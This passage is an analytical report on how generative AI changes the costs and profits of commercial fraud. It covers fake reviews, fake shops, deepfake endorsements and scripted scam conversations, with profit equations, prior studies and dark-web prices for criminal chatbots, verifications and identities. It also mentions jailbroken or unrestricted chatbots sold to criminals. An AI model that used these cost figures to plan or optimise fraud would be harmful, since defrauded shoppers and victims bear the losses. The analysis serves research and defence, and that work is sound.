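# How generative AI changes the unit economics of commercial fraud

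## What commercial fraud is and how to write down its costs

Commercial fraud is deception in buying and selling. Sellers buy reviews from people who never used the product, fake shops take orders they will not fill, advertisements show celebrities recommending products they never endorsed, and strangers on marketplaces talk people into sending deposits. Most of these frauds are older than the internet, but generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, has changed the cost of making them convincing. Large language models (LLMs), which generate ordinary language, can write the reviews and hold the conversations. Other models make deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio in which a person does or says something they never did.

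How much cheaper generative AI makes fraud depends on the unit economics, meaning what one unit of an activity costs and earns. Content cost is the cost of the words, images, video or website used to deceive. Every fraud also needs things that AI does not make, such as a verified account, a paid place in someone's social media feed, or a bank account that will accept stolen money, which economists call complementary inputs. These do not get cheaper just because content does, and where they make up most of the total cost, even free content lowers it only slightly.

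### Four frauds and their units

The unit of the fake-review trade is one review. A seller pays for each review, often through a broker, and earns the money back through extra sales. Shoppers bear the cost when they buy something worse than the reviews promised, and honest rivals lose sales. The trade gets some reviews written for free. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), which examined 500 reports of employment scams, lists fake reviews among the unpaid work that victims did for jobs that did not exist. Fake reviews can also support other frauds. *ScamFerret* (2025), a paper on detecting scam websites, warns that attackers could use them to build up a scam site's reputation.

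For a fake shop, the unit is one order. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* describes the usual sequence: a shopper clicks an advertisement, lands on a storefront that looks legitimate, places an order and receives a suspicious or counterfeit parcel from China. The shopper bears the loss unless a bank or card company refunds the money, and the operator keeps the price minus the cost of the advertisement and the parcel's contents.

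A fake endorsement exploits people's trust in a public figure. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes AI-made content claiming that the financial expert Martin Lewis had been arrested for encouraging followers to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. The story leads readers who trust Lewis to believe that he backed the platform. Video does this more vividly, and *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that generative tools have greatly reduced the cost of a convincing deepfake. The natural unit is one ad-won customer, a person who saw the advertisement and paid. That person loses the deposit, the fraudster gains it, and the advertising platform still earns its fee.

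The last of the four is the scripted conversation, and its unit is one conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) studies a version in which a seller lists garden furniture as free and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The furniture does not exist. When a buyer pays, the scammer shares the money with whoever supplied the accounts. The people who do the talking may gain nothing. Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminal groups have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

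### The profit equation

An attempt is one approach to one potential victim, whether or not that person pays. The average profit on an attempt is

profit per attempt = p·L·(1 − m) − (content + reach + handling) − F/N

The first term is income. The conversion rate p is the share of attempts that end in a payment, L is the amount the fraudster takes from each person who pays, and m is the share of L lost to launderers, refunds, and affiliates (partners who bring in customers for a commission).

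The bracket is the marginal cost, the cost of one more attempt once the operation is running. Content is the cost of whatever the fraudster newly makes for that attempt. Reach is the cost of getting it in front of the target, such as an advertising fee. Handling is the cost of what follows, such as taking payment, posting a parcel or fending off complaints.

F is the fixed cost of setting up a shop, account or persona, and N is the number of attempts it serves before a platform or a bank shuts it down.

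The basic rule comes from direct marketing: a campaign is profitable as long as the conversion rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of delivering one more message (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). *Spamalytics* gives the example of legitimate postal advertising, which at the low end of its estimates cost $250,000 to reach a million people. With a response rate of 2.15%, that produced 21,500 responses at about $12 each. The fuller equation for fraud adds the launderer's cut and the cost of being shut down, which a mail-order firm mostly doesn't face.

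The four frauds fit the equation in slightly different ways, chiefly because some content serves one person and some serves thousands.

| Fraud | Unit | What p·L stands for | Where AI-made content falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review | One review | Extra profit on the sales that the review brings in | Content: each review needs its own text |
| Fake shop | One order | Share of visitors who order × value of the order | F: one site serves every visitor |
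| Fake endorsement video | One ad-won customer | Share of viewers who pay × the deposit | F: one video runs until a platform removes it |
| Scripted conversation | One conversation | Share of conversations that end in payment × the sum sent | Content: every conversation needs new words |

An invented example shows how the terms offset each other. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, each payer loses $100, and launderers and refunds take 40%. Income per attempt is 0.02 × $100 × 0.6 = $1.20. Suppose also that each attempt costs 10 cents for content, 60 cents for reach and 10 cents for handling, plus 20 cents for its share of a $200 set-up that serves 1,000 attempts. The total cost is $1.00 per attempt, which leaves a profit of 20 cents. Dividing the cost by the success rate p shows that the fraudster spends $50 to win each payer and keeps $60 of the payment.

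The margin is fragile, even if the quality of the deception stays the same. The profit disappears if the platform removes the account after 500 attempts instead of 1,000, because the fixed cost per attempt doubles to 40 cents. It also disappears if launderers and refunds take 50% instead of 40%, because income falls to $1.00.

### How much cheap content can save

Call content's share of total cost s, and count in it both the content made for each attempt and the content inside F. Set total cost at 1. Then content costs s and everything else costs 1 − s. If content becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new total is

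1 − s + s/k

If the price falls a hundredfold, k = 100. In the example above, content is 10 cents out of a dollar, so s = 10%. The new total is 0.90 + 0.001 = 0.901, a saving of about 10%. If s is 80%, for example in a fraud whose main cost is paying people to talk, the new total is 0.20 + 0.008 = 0.208, which makes the fraud about 4.8 times cheaper.

The inputs whose cost stays the same limit the saving. Even if content were free, the total could not fall below 1 − s, so the 80% fraud can never become more than five times cheaper. A tenfold fall in the price of content already makes that fraud 3.6 times cheaper. After the hundredfold fall, content is less than 4% of the remaining cost, so the next generation of models can save the fraudster almost nothing. If the prices of the other inputs then doubled because more fraudsters were bidding for them, the total would rise from 0.208 to 0.408,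 and the fraud would be only about 2.5 times cheaper than it was originally, instead of 4.8 times.

So estimating s is most of the work, and it requires actual prices for accounts, advertising and tools as well as for AI.

The formula limits how far cost can fall, but not how much profit can rise. In the example with s = 10%, cost drops by 9.9 cents, but profit goes from 20 cents to almost 30, a rise of about half. When margins are thin, a small saving can make a marginal fraud worth running. The formula also holds the conversion rate p fixed, and AI may raise it. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) covers a trial with 22 people in which nearly half did what a chatbot asked and fewer than one in five did what a human asked. The trial is too small to be strong evidence, but any increase in p multiplies income, and the cost-share ceiling does not apply to it.

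### Herley's argument about non-payers

The best-known reasoning about a scammer's costs, in Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), begins with the question of why scammers still send emails promising a share of a stolen African fortune when such emails are widely ridiculed. Herley found that 51% of the messages on a website that collects these emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% named another West African country, although the scammers could easily have set their stories elsewhere.

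Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, answered by looking at the scammer's costs. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but once somebody replies, a person has to write back, possibly for weeks. Most of those who reply never pay because they get suspicious, ask a relative, or balk at the last step, and writing to them is the scammer's main expense.

Let d be the share of people who would pay if the scammer worked on them, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of working on someone who never pays. Working on everybody brings in d·G and costs (1 − d)·C per person, so it is profitable only if

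d > C / (G + C)

If 1 person in 100 would pay, each success has to net more than 99 times the cost of a failure. The profit equation gives the same condition if F/N is left out, d is read as p, and G is L·(1 − m) less the cost of one conversation.

If this condition fails, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue and can only guess who will pay. Herley modelled that guess as a score that ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and worked out the most profitable cut-off. With a gain nine times the cost and 1 person in 10 willing to pay, the best strategy is to pursue about 82% of the payers and 18% of the non-payers. With 1 in 100 willing to pay, the best strategy reaches only 34% of the payers, because pursuing more would mean spending too much on people who never pay. A tenfold drop in the number of payers therefore cuts the number of victims almost 24-fold.

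A scammer who emails strangers has no score showing who is likely to pay. Herley suggests that the absurd story filters out people who won't. Anyone who has seen the email before, or who types "Nigeria" into a search engine, drops out at no cost to the scammer. Few people still answer, but an unusually large share of them will pay. A more plausible email would bring more replies and more payers, but less profit.

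The calculation changes when conversation is cheap. Suppose a scammer can send one of two emails to the same million addresses, and each victim who pays is worth $1,000 after the launderer's cut. These figures are invented, though Herley also uses a cost of $20 per target in one example.

| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 40 |
| Income | $10,000 | $40,000 |
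| Profit at $20 a conversation | $8,000 | $0 |
| Profit at $0.20 a conversation | $9,980 | $39,600 |

At $20 a conversation the absurd story is more profitable, because the plausible one attracts 1,960 non-payers and the cost of the conversations uses up everything the payers bring in. At 20 cents the plausible story earns about four times as much as the absurd one and has four times as many victims. The plausible story becomes more profitable once the cost falls below about $15.80 a conversation, well before conversations are nearly free. Cheaper conversations also make small thefts worthwhile. Only 1 reply in 50 to the plausible story leads to a payment, so each payer must be worth more than $1,000 at $20 a conversation, but only more than $10 at 20 cents.

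Schneier and Raghavan (2023) reached this conclusion in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, soon after chatbots became widely available. They argued that the labour of persuasion limits scams. Once LLMs do the persuading, scammers can use subtler stories, which far more people will believe than the Nigerian prince. Squire is more cautious, noting that an AI-run scam still spends money on every conversation. It therefore works only if tokens (the units of text that AI providers bill for) are very cheap, if most of the people it talks to pay, or if the payoff is high enough to cover those who do not. The first condition looks the easiest to meet, since Squire's ten models held 1,200 simulated conversations for at most $18 in all.

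But a non-payer can also expose the account a scammer uses to collect money. This is usually a mule account, which belongs to a third party who passes on stolen money, often without knowing it. If the supposed victim is a decoy, the bank soon learns about the account. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) formally models this contest between AI scammers and AI decoys. In its simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys passed a certain share of the people replying. If a lost account costs the scammer $500, for example, 80 decoys among the 2,000 replies to the plausible story would cost $40,000, wiping out the whole profit at 20 cents a conversation. Herley had already proposed flooding scammers with decoys to waste their effort, but that becomes less effective as conversations get cheaper, while exposing their accounts does not.

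The evidence for Herley's explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. He counted what scam emails say but had no data on which ones make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and suggests that beginners may copy the Nigerian format because it is easy and familiar, and mostly fail with it, while a few better emails make most of the money. The two explanations lead to different predictions now that conversations are cheap. If the absurd story is a filter, scammers who automate their conversations should be dropping it, whereas a beginners' habit should persist whatever a conversation costs. The arithmetic about non-payers holds under either explanation, since it depends only on d, G and C.

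### Spamalytics: low yield at scale

Outsiders can rarely measure p. The classic exception is a 2008 study in which Kanich and colleagues observed a spam campaign from inside Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that criminals used to send junk mail. The researchers ran eight infected machines that relayed orders from Storm's controllers to the computers sending the spam, and they altered the orders they relayed. The spam would have gone out anyway, but its links now led to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy it advertised. The copy took no money or card details, but it logged everyone who reached the purchase page.

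The campaign sent almost 350 million emails in 26 days, and 28 people tried to buy, or about one for every 12.5 million emails. At an average price near $100, the sales would have come to $2,731.88.

Nearly all of the pharmacy emails failed before anyone saw the shop. At the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 68 in every million through to the inbox, Yahoo about 17, and Hotmail none. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site, one for every 33,000 emails, and about one visitor in 375 went on to the purchase page. A conversion rate is the product of the rates at each step, and spam filtering can affect it more than the shop does.

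Affiliate programmes of this kind paid commissions of 40–50%. Taking m as one half gives an income of about $3.90 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues put the market price of sending a million spam emails at a little under $80. A spammer who paid that price would have spent more than $25,000 to earn about $1,400, and would have needed delivery to be 20 times cheaper to break even.

Storm kept sending spam anyway. The researchers' explanation was that its owners were selling for themselves and did not pay the market price for delivery, so their real expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. They also warned strongly against using their conversion rate in any other context, because it came from one botnet, one kind of product and only 28 sales.

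Generative AI would have barely reduced Storm's costs. Storm's software already filled in templates, so content was close to free and s was close to zero. Better-written spam could have helped only by raising p, either by getting past more filters or by persuading more readers. N also mattered, because an early shutdown would have cut off paying customers from earlier emails as well as later mailings. Most people who clicked did so within a day, but a tenth of the clicks came between a week and a month after the email.

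### Why cheaper entry need not raise total takings

Making a fraud five times cheaper does not necessarily mean there will be five times as much of it, or that victims will lose five times as much money. The equation describes one fraudster and assumes that everyone else's behavior stays the same, but everyone else can use the same cheap tool.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies the economics of fisheries to phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages. Because nobody owns the sea, each boat keeps fishing as long as it covers its own costs, even when this reduces the fleet's total catch. Phishers likewise share a pool of potential victims that nobody owns. Money stolen by one phisher is not available to the next, and people who have lost money once are more careful afterwards. A single boss controlling all phishing would stop adding effort once the extra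 takings no longer covered the extra cost, but independent phishers keep arriving until the average one earns only what he could have made doing something else.

Suppose the average fraudster takes $10,000 a month when there are hardly any others, and $1,000 less for every thousand people committing fraud. People join until the average take falls to what a month of fraud costs them, including the wages they give up.

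| Monthly cost per fraudster | Number of fraudsters | Total taken per month |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 2,000 | $16 million |
| $6,000 | 4,000 | $24 million |
| $4,000 | 6,000 | $24 million |
| $1,000 | 9,000 | $9 million |

When the cost falls from $4,000 to $1,000, the number of people in the trade rises by half and victims' total losses fall by more than half. Herley and Florêncio concluded that total phishing losses were probably declining, and that a rising volume of phishing was a sign of hardship among phishers. But in the top rows, a fall from $8,000 to $6,000 raises total losses by half. Their conclusion holds only if the trade is already overcrowded, and they had not measured the curve. They relied on indirect evidence, such as a 2007 remark by PayPal's head of security that phishing was not among the company's five largest loss threats.

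They also acknowledged that people may stay in an unprofitable trade when they are badly informed or gambling on a lucky break, and stories of easy money keep attracting such newcomers.

American consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to Satyam and colleagues, so fraud does not appear to be undermining itself. However, these totals mix every kind of scam and cannot show what would have happened without AI. The fishery model also assumes that better tools make it cheaper to chase the same pool of victims, which may not hold for AI. Schneier and Raghavan expect subtler stories to enlarge the pool. If they are right, the whole curve moves up, and total losses can grow even while the average fraudster earns no more than before.

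*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found people in the romance-fraud business discussing a shrinking supply of targets and cheaper competitors. Some were moving to handcrafted conversations, which earn more per customer. This is roughly what we would expect in a crowded trade, though forum posts are weak evidence of amounts.

Fraudsters also compete for advertising. Fake shops and fake endorsements mostly reach people through ads, and platforms commonly sell ad space by auction. If each fraudster takes in $20 per customer and spends $8 on content, $2 on handling and $10 on advertising, they break even. If content then drops to 8 cents, each can afford to bid up to $17.92 for advertising. When they are bidding mainly against each other, the price will climb towards that figure and the platform will collect the saving. When honest advertisers set the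 price, the fraudsters keep the saving. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) derives an extreme version for legitimate online products, in which the number of sellers grows without limit as the cost of entry nears zero, the attention each one gets shrinks towards nothing, and profit stays at zero throughout.

All these models assume that anyone can join, but parts of the fraud business are not open to everyone. In the podcast conversation *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, McKenzie describes moving the money as the constraint that remains once persuasion is cheap, because banks employ teams of analysts to spot illegal transfers and make the people behind them identify themselves. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found that a small group of users who connect the different stages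 of the business accounts for most of the useful output. Generative AI has so far spread through that same group without reorganizing the trade. If an input stays scarce, such as a bank account that can receive stolen money without triggering an alarm, its owner can charge more as the number of would-be fraudsters grows. This raises m in the equation and can offset much of the savings from cheap content.

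## Collecting the prices of tools, accounts and reach

Many of the prices needed to estimate content's share of a fraud's cost are public. Sellers need strangers to be able to find them, so fake-account businesses post live price lists on their websites, and criminal software sellers advertise on forums and in Telegram channels. It is much harder to tell whether anyone pays the advertised price and whether the goods work.

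### Where the prices come from

Adverts are the most plentiful evidence. The security company Group-IB monitors dark-web forums, and its *Weaponized AI* (2026) gives the prices that sellers there ask for chatbots, face-swapping tools and forged identities. Among reports from other security companies, Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* gives another chatbot price, and DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* covers ready-made advertising accounts.

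Academic researchers collect adverts more systematically. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues used 145 keywords to search nine underground marketplaces and forums for criminal chatbots. They collected 13,353 listings up to October 2023, of which only 25 offered such a chatbot.

Some of the trade goes through guarantee markets, Telegram groups whose operator holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Adverts there deserve a little more trust, since a seller who cheats may not get paid, but a group can still fill up with offers that nobody takes.

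Payments are firmer evidence. Many of these sellers take cryptocurrency, and its public ledger, the blockchain, shows every payment into a given address. Investigators who know a seller's address can add up the seller's income from it. But the ledger does not show what each payer bought or whether it arrived, and the seller may have other addresses that nobody has linked to them.

The best price series covers only the text-message verification of new accounts. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards to sell the use of a number for that single text. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers found 17 vendors,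 narrowed them to the ten with the most web traffic, and calculate the index from four at a time, with the rest in reserve. They also record how many verifications each vendor has in stock. Their *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) analyzes the first year of data.

Other prices come only from interviews with insiders. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues spoke to insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025 and learned the prices of a purchased identity and a ready-made investment site.

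### The prices

These are prices for what AI supplies.

| Item | Price | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM tokens for one simulated scam conversation | 1.5 cents or less on average | 2026 | Squire's measured bill |
| Voice-cloning subscription | Under $10 a month | 2025 | Retail price, Group-IB |
| Criminal chatbot | $30–$200 a month | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |
| Criminal chatbot advertised as running on its seller's own machines | $300 a month | 2025–26 | Asking price, Trend Micro |
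| Deepfake photo or video made to order | $10–$50 | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |
| Set of synthetic identity photos and documents | $5–$15 | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |
| Voice system for scam calls | $1,000–$3,000 | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |
| Live face-swapping software | $1,000–$10,000 | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |

Avatar-video makers and website builders are ordinary retail products, so anyone making an estimate can read their current prices on the companies' own pages.

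The next prices are for inputs that a fraudster has to get from somewhere else.

| Item | Price | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification of one account, average across platforms | Russia $0.08, UK $0.10, US $0.26, Australia $3.24, Japan $4.93 | July 2024–July 2025 | Vendors' listed prices, University of Cambridge |
| The same, worldwide average for one platform | Meta and Shopify $0.08, Amazon $0.12, Telegram $0.89, WhatsApp $1.02 | July 2024–July 2025 | Vendors' listed prices, University of Cambridge |
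| Ready-made Google Ads account | £5–€300 | Undated | Asking price, DomainTools |
| Purchased identity for a social media profile | $70–$100 | 2022–2025 | Insider interviews, Gressel and colleagues |
| Copy of an investment website, with its code | A little over $200 | 2022–2025 | One insider's second-hand account, Gressel and colleagues |
| Software for sending bulk email | $50–$1,000 | 2025 | Asking price, Group-IB |
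| A million spam emails | Just under $80 | 2008 | Market price cited by Kanich and colleagues |
| 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments | About €10 | 2022 | Earlier study cited by the University of Cambridge |

Advertising, laundering and hosting are missing because none has a standard price. Advertising prices change from one auction to the next. Launderers usually take a percentage that varies with the sum and the risk that a bank will freeze it. Their fee belongs in m in the profit equation. An ordinary web host charges a few dollars a month for a small site, while one that ignores complaints can charge much more.

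The most expensive item in either table is an AI tool, while a phone verification costs cents. The cost per attempt depends on how many attempts each purchase serves. Face-swapping software at $1,000 adds $10 to each video call if it serves 100 calls and 10 cents if it serves 10,000. A criminal chatbot at $200 a month, used for 2,000 conversations a month, adds 10 cents to each, more than six times what Squire paid for tokens.

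Investment websites were already cheap, which limits what AI can save. The $200 price comes from a trafficked worker in Cambodia, who had heard from a team leader that such sites were cheap. That is weak evidence, but Group-IB gives a similar order of magnitude, $150 to $900, for the ready-made fake bank pages sold by a group that Spanish police dismantled in October 2025. A fraudster who could already buy a working copy for $200 saves at most $200 per site when an AI tool builds one for free. Fraudsters seldom paid professional web designers, so comparing the AI tool with a designer's fee would greatly overstate the saving. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the forum study mentioned earlier, most cybercrime relies on website templates, scripts and code that criminals already share.

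Verification by text message, a non-AI input, costs about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verifications became 12% more expensive for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Buyers need local numbers for both apps because the phone number reveals an account's country. Facebook and Instagram accounts can be registered in one country and used in another, and the researchers found no link between their prices and elections. This supports the earlier point that more would-be fraudsters can bid up the price of a scarce input, although here the rise was modest.

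### How a price can mislead

A working account can cost much more than a single verification attempt, because some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another, mostly because the two used different kinds of phone number. If a buyer pays the US average of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a verified account costs about $1.24 from the first provider and at most 29 cents from the second. A newly verified account also has no history, and platforms often limit what new accounts can do, which probably explains why Google Ads accounts with an established record of trust sell for up to €300.

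We also can't tell from an asking price how many people pay it. Group-IB counts at least three active sellers of criminal chatbots and thinks they "likely" have more than 1,000 customers in total. A thousand customers paying $30 to $200 a month would bring in $30,000 to $200,000 a month, which is very little for a product said to be changing the whole criminal economy. Group-IB's text gives the price range as $30 to $200, but its price list gives $50 to $200. Its headline comparison with a Netflix subscription relies on the bottom of the range.

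Some sellers take payment and never provide a working product. Lin and colleagues identified 14 chatbot services and obtained working copies of nine, seven of them by paying. Three others took payment, promised access by email and sent nothing, so at least ten sellers were paid and three did not deliver. At that rate, which comes from a tiny sample, a $90 subscription costs about $130 per working chatbot. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes a similar attempt to buy access, in which the seller eventually supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency. The 2026 data in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* show a notable increase in a newer scam, in which sellers pretend to resell access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

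A product that does arrive may be an ordinary model with a new name. Lin and colleagues found that four of the services they had obtained ran on OpenAI's commercial models. One seller in the Cambridge forum study eventually conceded that its much-reported product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anybody could get the same results without it. Trend Micro found the pattern continuing in late 2025, with a free tool that passes its users' requests to several commercial models. Subscribers to these services therefore pay mainly for packaging and for not having to work around a model's refusals. The forum researchers suggest using such prices to track how well safeguards work. If sellers can charge more over time for output that mainstream models won't produce, the models' safeguards are probably getting harder to evade.

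The prices in Lin and colleagues' study are a useful baseline, though the study is now mostly of historical interest because the models it tested date from 2023 and are several generations old. Eight of the 14 services charged by the month, from $64.98 to $199, and the best-known of them, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months. Two years later, Group-IB found sellers asking $30 to $200. The lowest price has roughly halved, and the highest is about the same.

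### How much criminals use AI

Group-IB reports that new dark-web discussions with AI terms in the title rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of the rise came after the release of ChatGPT, when the yearly count jumped from 4,592 in 2022 to 24,084 in 2023. The count for 2025 was slightly lower, at 23,621. Group-IB also found that the number of usernames offering deepfakes for getting past identity checks rose from 15 to 50 in 2024, and it projected 76 for 2025. The increase in sellers is real, but it is from a very small base, and a count of sellers doesn't measure how many people buy. It therefore can't confirm the impression, given by adverts and press coverage, that criminals took up AI quickly and in large numbers.

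Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring use. *All the Pieces Matter!* searched for 32 AI-related expressions in 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, dating from 2018 to January 2026. It found a match in 1,102, or 0.30%. Mentions were rare overall, but their monthly number was about 20 times higher after ChatGPT's release than before it.

Where the mentions appeared matters more for the costs of fraud. About 62% were in the hacking community. AI had hardly come up in the communities where people talk about getting money out. There were three mentions in the one that discusses banks, the first in May 2024, and five in the one that discusses laundering, the first in February 2025. However, keyword counts miss people who use a chatbot without mentioning it.

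For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre drew 97,895 discussion threads from underground forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025, and two of them analysed about 3,200 in detail. They later extended the data to July 2026. They found many requests for free access to criminal chatbots and much speculation about what the tools might do, but no significant evidence of anyone using one successfully. Interest had been falling since early 2024. ReliaQuest, another security company, also sees criminals turning from dedicated chatbots to mainstream models, often through discounted resold accounts.

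The Cambridge researchers did find AI in schemes that already depended on volume and earned little per unit, such as websites filled with ads, social media bots, mass-produced e-books and some romance scams. From January 2026 they saw many forum users adopt Claude for ordinary programming. Even so, a typical complaint that year came from people who had finished a project with AI's help but could not make money from it.

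Their method also shows how easily a researcher can overstate adoption by reading only the threads that mention a new tool. They had an LLM pick out threads about using AI to write code or to hack, and it selected 2,603. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. The rest were longer and more interesting than the average thread, but on their own they would have been wholly misleading, because the LLM returned only the kind of AI use it had been prompted to find. Random samples showed that other uses were far more common.

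Open forums also give only a partial view. Organised groups have no reason to discuss their methods there, and the Cambridge researchers say their data offer little direct insight into deepfakes in commercial fraud, which seem to be confined to more professional operations. Gressel and colleagues heard from insiders that scam compounds already use LLMs widely. The two findings are compatible if large organisations with hundreds of staff writing messages gain much more from automation than a teenager on a forum does. Estimating the adoption rate for a particular fraud therefore requires knowing who runs it, since neither an average over all cybercrime nor a seller's advert gives the right figure.

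### The claim of a hundredfold fall

Unico, an identity-verification company that works mostly in Latin America, and Liminal, a market-research firm, have published a single figure for the fall in the cost of fraud. Liminal's *New Report* (2026) says the cost of running a "sophisticated attack" has fallen "more than 100x", and the trade publication Biometric Update ran the claim under the headline *Cost of AI fraud has fallen by a hundredfold*. The advertisement for the two companies' webinar, Liminal's *The New Economics of Fraud*, says the cost has fallen "by as much as 100x", which makes 100x a maximum instead of a minimum. None of the three lists what the attack consists of or what each part cost before and after.

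The closest thing to a calculation is in an announcement by Unico, which says that attacks that used to need $1,000 of hardware now need software subscriptions costing less than $5 a month. Biometric Update's *Unico warns AI-enabled sophisticated fraud attacks could spike 550% in 2026* (2026) gives the figures as R$5,000 and less than R$30. If the claim is based on these figures, the ratio is between 170 and 200, well over a hundredfold.

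But the comparison is between a one-off purchase and one month of a subscription. Over a year the subscription costs $60, and the hardware costs about 17 times as much. If the hardware lasts three years, it costs about $28 a month, less than six times the subscription. The comparison also covers only the equipment for making the fake, and leaves out the cost of the account, the identity, reaching a victim and getting the money out.

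The prices in the tables show how much that omission matters. Suppose a fraudster makes 100 attempts, each using an identity bought for $85, the middle of the range that insiders reported. The old hardware adds $10 to each attempt, for a total of $95, while a $5 subscription adds 5 cents, for a total of $85.05. The equipment is 200 times cheaper, but each attempt is only about 10% cheaper. With only ten attempts, the hardware adds $100 to each and the subscription adds 50 cents, so switching cuts the total per attempt by a little more than half, from $185 to $85.50.

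AI may also replace the purchased identity. If a $10 set of synthetic photos and documents passes the same checks as the $85 identity, the cost of an attempt in the first example falls from $95 to $10.05, or about ninefold. The insiders' prices of $70 to $100 date from 2022, when synthetic sets were less common, so the fact that people paid them does not prove that the cheaper sets fail.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Unico says in another piece, *Is it real?*, that what now costs less than $6 a month once required "Hollywood budgets". Measured against a film studio's budget, the fall in price would be many thousandfold, but few fraudsters ever spent that much. They used cheaper methods or committed a different fraud.

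*Identity Fraud Intelligence* (2026), a joint report by Unico and Liminal, draws on signals from Unico's verification products between June 2025 and April 2026. Those products can record how often people try to fool a face check and how sophisticated the attempts are, but not what the fraudsters paid for their tools. The attacks are attempts to impersonate someone at a bank or retailer, which is only one component of the four frauds considered here. Unico, which sells the defence, says its technology blocks 100% of attempts. If so, attacks on its customers earn nothing, whatever the tools cost.

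Liminal's other figures also need checking against their sources. Liminal's *The new economics of AI fraud* (2026) says that Group-IB tracked $347 million in losses across 8,065 deepfake attempts, which would be about $43,000 each. In Group-IB's report, the $347 million is the total damage from verified deepfake incidents in the second quarter of 2025, while the 8,065 are attempts to get past identity checks on loan applications at one financial institution between January and August.

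## Estimating the cost of a fake review

Of the four frauds, the fake review has the best data from before generative AI, so it is a good first test of the prices collected above. The quantity to estimate is

cost per surviving review = (text + account + purchase) ÷ survival rate

Text is the cost of writing the review, and account is the cost of the profile that posts it. Purchase is the cost of buying the product, which matters on sites that show whether a reviewer bought it. The survival rate is the share of fake reviews that stay online long enough to be useful. If each review costs $10 and half survive, each useful review costs $20.

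### The trade before AI

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers for Amazon products. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews, then tracked those products on Amazon. On an average day in 2020 they counted about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

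Almost none of the sellers had a well-known brand. Trademark records were found for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. Sellers recruited Americans who already had an Amazon account and a history of reviews. The recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review, and received a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Because the recruit had bought the item, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

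The campaigns nearly doubled the number of new reviews per week and raised their average rating from 4.3 stars to 4.5, but the rating fell back within two to four weeks. One-star reviews became more common once recruiting stopped. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of the ratings two months later were one-star. He and colleagues concluded that sellers mostly used fake reviews to hide poor quality, and seldom to help good new products get established.

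Sales rose too, but many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's unusually large deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers just before or during this purge and got little for it, so those products served as a comparison group for the other 1,307. The 1,307 products improved their place in Amazon's sales ranking by about 16%, while the comparison products slipped by about 22%, a gap of 0.375 on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. The gap vanished when they repeated the analysis with the purge dated four weeks earlier or later, which supports their interpretation. But the purge coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns, which changed what people bought, and 74 products is a small comparison group.

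### The cost of a verified-purchase review

The refund costs the seller less than it seems to, because the recruit's payment comes back to the seller through Amazon. He and colleagues give the net cost as

cost of one review = P × (1 − λ + τ + f + c) + commission

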